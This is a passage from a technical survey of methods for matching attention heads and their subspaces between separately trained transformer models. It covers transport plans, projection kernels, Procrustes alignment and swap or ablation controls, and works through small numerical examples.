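Each head of A distributes an equal share of the total weight, and each head of B receives an equal share. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla, 2023) derives a measure of this kind for comparing networks of different sizes neuron by neuron. The measure is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so it behaves like an ordinary distance.

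When two models have equal numbers of heads, however, a transport plan has no advantage over one-to-one matching, because the best plan is itself a one-to-one pairing, as Shah and Khosla (2025) explain in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. The total cost is linear in the plan's weights, so it is lowest at a corner of the set of permitted plans, and in this case the corners are the one-to-one pairings.

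A transport plan only averages the similarities of pairs of heads and does not measure what several heads produce together. In the example, a table that puts 60% of $f$'s weight on $B_1$ and 40% on $B_2$ would describe the division of work correctly. But it scores only $0.6 \times 0.83 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.72$, so the method selects the one-to-one pairing. One can add a term that rewards spreading the weights, but the amount of spreading then depends on the term's strength.

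Transport plans produce split matches when the numbers of heads differ, but the fixed sums can force bad matches. If model A has three copies of $f$ and one head for $g$, while model B has one head for each, three quarters of A's weight belongs to $f$ but B's head for $f$ can receive only half. The remaining quarter has to go to B's head for $g$, and the score falls to 0.75 even though both models perform the same functions. Weighting each head by the size of its contribution instead of equally would reduce this problem.

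Linear regression is another kind of many-to-many matching, and it does take account of sums. It finds that

$$f = 3B_1 - 2B_2,$$

which is exact. The negative weight is essential, because removing the unwanted $g$ from $B_1$ requires subtracting some of $B_2$. A transport plan has no negative weights and so can't express this relation.

### Comparing what heads span

Subspace matching needs a measure of how much two sets of directions overlap. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two subspaces with $m$ dimensions each, and let the columns of $U$ and $U'$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span them. The singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in $S$ and any direction in $S'$, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Yamagiwa, Takase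 and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, combine the angles into a single number:

$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top}U' \rVert_F^2 .$$

The projection kernel of two $m$-dimensional subspaces is $m$ if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If each subspace is spanned by directions from the same set of perpendicular directions, the kernel equals the number of directions they share.

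In the example, the outputs of B's heads span the same plane as $f$ and $g$, so the projection kernel is 2, its maximum. Subspace matching therefore captures the full agreement that one-to-one matching understated.

It doesn't always do so. Suppose the work is evenly split, so that both heads of model B write $0.5f + 0.5g$. Every pair of heads then has a similarity of 0.71, so the choice of pairing is arbitrary. B's two heads are also copies of each other and span only one dimension, so no weighted sum of them can reproduce $f$ alone. The projection kernel falls to 1, even though the layers' summed outputs are still identical.

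The answer also depends on whether we compare the span of the heads' recorded outputs, as we have so far, or their weights, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ use the same attention pattern and have OV matrices $E_f = r_f w_f^{\top}$ and $E_g = r_g w_g^{\top}$, where the reading directions $r_f$ and $r_g$ are perpendicular, as are the writing directions $w_f$ and $w_g$. Each of B's heads then writes along both $w_f$ and $w_g$, even in the evenly split case, so the two models write to the same subspace.

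| Comparison | B splits the work 0.6 to 0.4 | B splits it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one pairing | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Best transport plan | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Dimensions shared by the heads' outputs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Dimensions shared by the directions written to | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Similarity of the summed outputs | 1 | 1 |

Comparing the directions that heads write along is the most forgiving of these methods, but it can also make the opposite error and match heads that do different things. Two heads can write along the same directions after attending to different tokens. For example, a head that copies the first name mentioned and a head that copies the last might have identical OV circuits, and the projection kernel of their output weights would not distinguish them.

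The summed output is correct in both columns but doesn't show which heads do what. Summing over a small group of heads rather than the whole layer makes it useful.

### Aligning the residual streams

Separately trained models use different coordinates for their residual streams, so a direction in one has no meaning in the other. For example, if we randomly rotate the residual stream of a copy of GPT-2 small and adjust all its weights to match, the copy behaves identically to the original. But the projection kernel between a head and its copy falls from 64 to about the value for two unrelated subspaces. (GPT-2's normalisation requires the rotation to leave one direction fixed, which hardly affects the kernel values.)

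For random subspaces with $d_h$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions, Yamagiwa and colleagues give the average projection kernel as $d_h^2/d$, which is 5.3 for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation is only 0.11.

One can find the rotation between two models by running both on the same texts. Let the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be their residual stream vectors at the same token positions. An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings the two closest together:

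$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X_B R - X_A \rVert_F^2 = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } X_B^{\top}X_A = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

A direction $w$ in model B, written as a row vector, becomes $wR$ in A's coordinates. If the models have different widths, the fit can still map the narrower stream into the wider one.

Researchers should fit the rotation on different texts from the ones they use to compare heads, and the fit has to use much more than the heads being compared. A rotation can make any two 64-dimensional subspaces coincide, so fitting a new rotation for each pair of heads, using only those heads' directions, would make every pair match perfectly. Fitting one rotation for the whole residual stream avoids this, because the same rotation has to suit every head.

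A fit that is good overall can still be poor for some heads. Directions in which the activations vary a lot dominate the squared error, so the fit may align directions with less variation badly, and a head that reads one of those would appear to have no counterpart. The two streams may also differ by more than a rotation. Measuring the remaining error separately in the directions a head uses shows whether a low score for that head is trustworthy.

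Attention patterns can be compared between models without aligning their residual streams, because the patterns have no residual stream coordinates. The overlap between two heads within one model doesn't depend on coordinates either, because a rotation moves both subspaces together. In a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a large overlap between what the two main previous-token heads write and what the top induction head's key weights read, and small overlaps for the other pairs they displayed. One could compute these overlaps within each of two models and match heads that have similar connections, without aligning the streams. This search would be harder than linear assignment, because how well one pair matches depends on how the other heads are matched.

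### Earlier work on neurons

Researchers compared these kinds of matching on the neurons of image classifiers before applying them to attention heads. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network with five convolutional layers from different random starts, reaching accuracies of 58.7% to 58.8%. They correlated the activity of each unit in one copy with that of every unit in the same layer of another, then matched the units both one-to-one and by best match.

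For many units, both methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. If one network represents faces with six units and the other with five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

Some units had no good match under either method. The share of units whose best correlation was 0.5 or lower was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The middle layers were the hardest to match, much as Bali and colleagues later found for attention heads in deeper transformers.

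Li and colleagues then predicted each unit as a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A fairly good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that small groups of units span similar subspaces in different networks, while the individual units within a group differ. The 0.6 to 0.4 split would produce this pattern.

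The evidence covers only the first two layers. In the other three, even a map trained without a penalty predicted poorly, with errors of 0.43 to 0.48, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 under the strongest penalty. A mild penalty gave a lower error than no penalty in all three layers, although the unpenalised map could have used the same weights. So at least part of the failure must come from how the maps were trained, and the results don't show that the networks' middle layers have little in common.

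Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate techniques with one definition. Record each neuron's activity on all the test inputs as a vector $z$. A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if every neuron in each group lies close to the span of the other group:

$$\text{dist}(z_x, \text{span}(Y)) \le \epsilon \lVert z_x \rVert, \qquad \text{dist}(z_y, \text{span}(X)) \le \epsilon \lVert z_y \rVert .$$

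They prove that the union of two matches is also a match, so one largest match always contains all the others. They also prove that every match is a union of simple matches, which cannot be broken down further. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron, whereas if all the simple matches were very large, the networks would differ in detail.

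When the tolerance is zero, the definition gives one simple match for heads A and B in the example, with two heads on each side. Once the tolerance reaches 0.55, $f$ matches $B_1$ alone and $g$ matches $B_2$ alone. The size of the groups therefore depends on the tolerance as well as on the models. In the evenly split case, nothing matches until the tolerance reaches 0.71.

Wang and colleagues found very little agreement. In most convolutional layers only a small share of neurons belonged to any match, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. Layers near the input or output sometimes agreed more, but few of their simple matches were small. They attribute the agreement near the output to accurate networks having to give similar answers, and the agreement near the input partly to those layers having few dimensions.

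They leave open whether the networks really differ or the measure is bad. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019), a reply to their paper, gives reasons to doubt the measure. One is that the definition is all or nothing. Suppose each network can reproduce every neuron of the other except for a part 0.4 times the neuron's length, and so explains 84% of its squared length. No neurons match at a tolerance of 0.3, but all of them match at 0.5. A score for how much of each neuron the other network explains would avoid this jump.

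Each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which can lead training to favor some sets of neurons over others that span the same subspace. No such constraint determines how heads with the same attention pattern divide content, so individual heads are less likely than individual neurons to match between models.

### Splitting heads into directions

If whole heads are too coarse, one can split them. Three recent studies do this with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK circuit,

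$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, the $v_k$ likewise, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of piece $k$. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then a sum of $d_h$ terms, $\sigma_k (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, examined these terms in GPT-2 small, mainly on the sentences about John and Mary. They discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. A previous-token head mostly used a single term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it compares whole tokens.

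The small number of terms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule for discarding noise tends to leave few terms. Suppose the 64 terms were random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 that happened to add up to 8. Without the four or five largest, the rest would add up to about zero, so the rule would keep only those four or five.

Better evidence is that a head tended to use the same terms from prompt to prompt, and that interventions affected the model's performance. Franco and Crovella removed or strengthened what an earlier head wrote in the selected directions, and as a control did the same with an equal number of the later head's other directions. Removing the selected signal generally made the model worse at supplying the right name, and strengthening it generally made the model better. The interventions changed the residual stream very little, and the cosine similarity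 between its vectors before and after was generally above 0.999.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) also split the OV circuits and MLP layers of GPT-2 small into directions in *Beyond Components*. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction, with a penalty that favoured dropping directions. On the John and Mary task, the model kept about 9% of the directions and gave the same answer as before in 77% of cases. On a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, it kept about 5% and gave the same answer in only 33% of cases, so a small set of directions does not always preserve behaviour.

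Ahmad and colleagues' main example is head 9.6, a name mover. One of its directions separates names (average activation +3.5) from words for actions (−4.4). Another responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues describe these as independent computations in one head, though they acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes. But the first two could equally be parts of a single job, since a head that moves names has to find them.

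In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a head as a channel with two gates. Information passes from one token to another if the two tokens activate the two sides of the same QK piece and the source token also activates a direction that the OV circuit reads. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, one QK piece links words about festivals with words about holidays and seasons, so that "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Setting that piece's strength to zero disrupted the link. Other directions in the same head seem to have a different role, which Cho and colleagues call "position localization".

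A language model wrote the descriptions of these directions. Cho and colleagues warn that such descriptions can look plausible even for random directions, so a high-scoring description does not prove that the direction has a function. Their test of removing a piece is stronger evidence.

None of this work matches heads or directions between models. Franco and Crovella studied only GPT-2 small, as did Ahmad and colleagues. Cho and colleagues studied ten models, but each one separately. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared heads within each of three small models.

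Even within one model, overlap between subspaces poorly identifies heads with the same function. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by how much their weights overlapped, then checked which pairs belonged to the same known class. On average, a pair from the same class had about an 81% chance of ranking above one that wasn't. But such pairs are rare (there are only 15 pairs of induction heads, for example), and the average area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.047, where a perfect ranking would score 1. Their overlap measure, the projection kernel, did better than the four other measures they tried, but a match based on it alone would still probably often be wrong. Comparing two models would add alignment errors.

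Cho and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They represented each head by its strongest QK directions and found that heads with closer representations had more similar attention, but the relationship was weak. They suggest that different layers of one model may not use well-aligned coordinates.

### Whether singular directions are the right pieces

In the example, matching singular directions can recover the correspondence between the models. When the work is split 0.6 to 0.4, the OV matrix of $B_1$ is $0.6E_f + 0.4E_g$. Its singular values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the corresponding components are exactly $f$ and $g$. $B_2$ has the same components with the singular values swapped, so the values for each function add up to 1 across the two heads, as in model A.

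With an even split, the two singular values are equal, and the decomposition is no longer unique. The matrix $0.5E_f + 0.5E_g$ is also equal to

$$\tfrac14 (r_f + r_g)(w_f + w_g)^{\top} + \tfrac14 (r_f - r_g)(w_f - w_g)^{\top},$$

and a computer could return either version, or any of infinitely many others. The plane that contains the pieces is still fixed, but the pieces themselves are not. When singular values are merely close, a small difference between two refits can turn the directions a long way. Matching singular directions one-to-one can therefore fail for the same reason as matching heads one-to-one. It is safer to group directions with similar strengths and compare the subspaces they span.

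Singular directions are also perpendicular by construction, but the directions a head uses for different roles need not be. If two roles write along directions 60 degrees apart, the head's singular directions can't include both.

Learned units, such as those of Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and parameter decomposition, avoid this restriction. One could match them between models by linear assignment. The results in the previous sections are about units within single models, so they do not show whether a unit learned from one model has a counterpart in another.

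A researcher who matches units between models needs to know how well the units match when the decomposition method is trained twice on one model, from different random starts. If only 60% of the units from one run had a close match in the other, a figure of 55% between two different models would be nearly as high as the method allows. Without that baseline, the researcher might attribute mismatches to differences between the models when the method's instability caused them.

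### When flexible matching finds agreement anywhere

The main objection to all these alternatives is that a sufficiently flexible method will find agreement between any two models. A one-to-one pairing of 12 heads has finitely many options. A regression between 12 heads and 12 heads has 144 adjustable numbers, and a rotation of a 768-dimensional residual stream has 294,528. If a more flexible method scores higher, the models may share functions that simpler methods missed, or the method may just have more freedom to fit the data.

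Larger groups of heads overlap more by chance. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, and two random subspaces of that size overlap by about 8% of the maximum. Ten heads can write to 640 dimensions. Two 640-dimensional subspaces must share at least 512 dimensions, because there are only 768 in total, and random ones overlap by about 83%. All 12 heads in a layer can together fill the whole space, so any two layers could match perfectly. A group's subspace score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of random groups of the same size.

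However, two heads can pass a test against chance without matching closely. The overlap between two random heads varies so little that a projection kernel of 7, only 11% of the maximum, would be 15 standard deviations above average. Yamagiwa and colleagues also caution against using their formula for significance tests, because even the overlaps in GPT-2 small closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread.

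Shah and Khosla matched the neurons of Llama and Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, using one transport plan for the neurons within each pair of layers and another for the layers. They fitted the plans on 80% of 2,552 prompts and used the rest to test how well one model's activations predicted the other's. As a control, they shuffled which layers corresponded but kept the fitted matches between neurons.

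| Models | Transport plan | Layers shuffled | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The full method did best every time, but shuffling the layers lowered the score by only 0.01 to 0.05. In four of the six comparisons, the shuffled version did better than matching each layer with its single best counterpart. Shah and Khosla expected this control to do fairly well because it still matches neurons as well as possible within each pair of layers. Most of the score therefore comes from something other than finding the right layers. Combining several layers may help by averaging out noise. The evidence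 for a specific correspondence between layers is the small difference between the first two columns of scores, not the size of the scores in the first column.

A control with untrained models can reveal similarity that comes from the architecture and the test texts. Two untrained transformers may have almost identical attention patterns, because small random query and key weights produce nearly uniform attention. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is more useful, since any good matches between them can't come from something both models learned. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for image networks and found little similarity near the output.

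Held-out prompts guard against overfitting, but randomly chosen ones may be too similar to those used for the fit. For a head that handles both succession and acronyms, a stricter test would be to fit the match on prompts for one task and check it on prompts for the other.

Limiting group size guards against groups that match only because they are large. The union of two matches is also a match under Wang and colleagues' definition, so a larger matching group is not additional evidence. It would be better to look for the smallest group that matches within a fixed tolerance and report how the score rises with group size for both chosen and random groups.

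### Swapping and ablating matched parts

These controls all concern similarity, but similar parts may still play different roles in their models. A direct test of whether they play the same role is to replace a group of heads in model A with the matched group from model B, after converting the output of B's group to A's coordinates.

In the example, replacing only the head for $f$ with $B_1$ makes the layer write

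$$0.6f + 0.4g + g = 0.6f + 1.4g,$$

which is too little of one function and too much of the other. Replacing both heads with both of B's gives $f+g$, as before. The result is the same kind for an even split, where replacing one head gives $0.5f + 1.5g$ and replacing both changes nothing. This test therefore identifies the pair of heads as the matching unit in both cases, including the one in which the comparison of output subspaces failed.

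A successful swap needs controls. Swapping an unmatched group of the same size should fail, and swapping activations recorded on a different text should fail too. The second control is needed because a head's output may be useful for reasons unrelated to the function being tested, as Quirke's transfer experiments showed. Swapping whole layers may succeed without revealing anything about heads.

Ablation is a simpler test that needs no conversion between coordinates. If two groups correspond, removing each from its own model should hurt performance on the same texts. The researcher has to compare the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size. They also have to remove each group as a whole, because backup heads can compensate for the loss of only some of its heads.

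Before applying any of these methods to two language models, a researcher can test them on cases where the answer is known. One way is to copy a model, then renumber the copy's heads, rotate its residual stream and move content between heads that attend alike. A sound method should find a complete match between the original and the copy. The researcher can also test the methods on the small models described earlier, where effective subspace attention gives a reference answer.

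### When one-to-one matching is the better choice

A good one-to-one match is the strongest evidence that two heads correspond, because one-to-one matching has the least freedom to fit the data. It doesn't fit a rotation to the heads or use a table of weights, so a high score is hard to explain as an artefact of the method. If two heads share a distinctive attention pattern, copy the same content and affect the same predictions, there is no benefit to matching them as part of a group.

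Some uses also require matching individual heads. For example, to transfer an edit from one head to another model, a researcher has to know which head to change. The best merges described in the previous section paired whole heads. Matching whole heads is also simpler than matching groups or subspaces, so it is less likely to fit noise when there are few test texts.

A reasonable procedure is to start with one-to-one matching and record how well each pair matches on held-out texts. Heads that match poorly are candidates for a group, especially if several heads in their layer have similar attention patterns. The researcher can then add heads to the group one at a time, stopping when the summed outputs agree and swapping the groups preserves the model's behaviour. If that happens only when the group includes most of the layer, the result shows that the layers are similar but doesn't establish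 a match between their heads.
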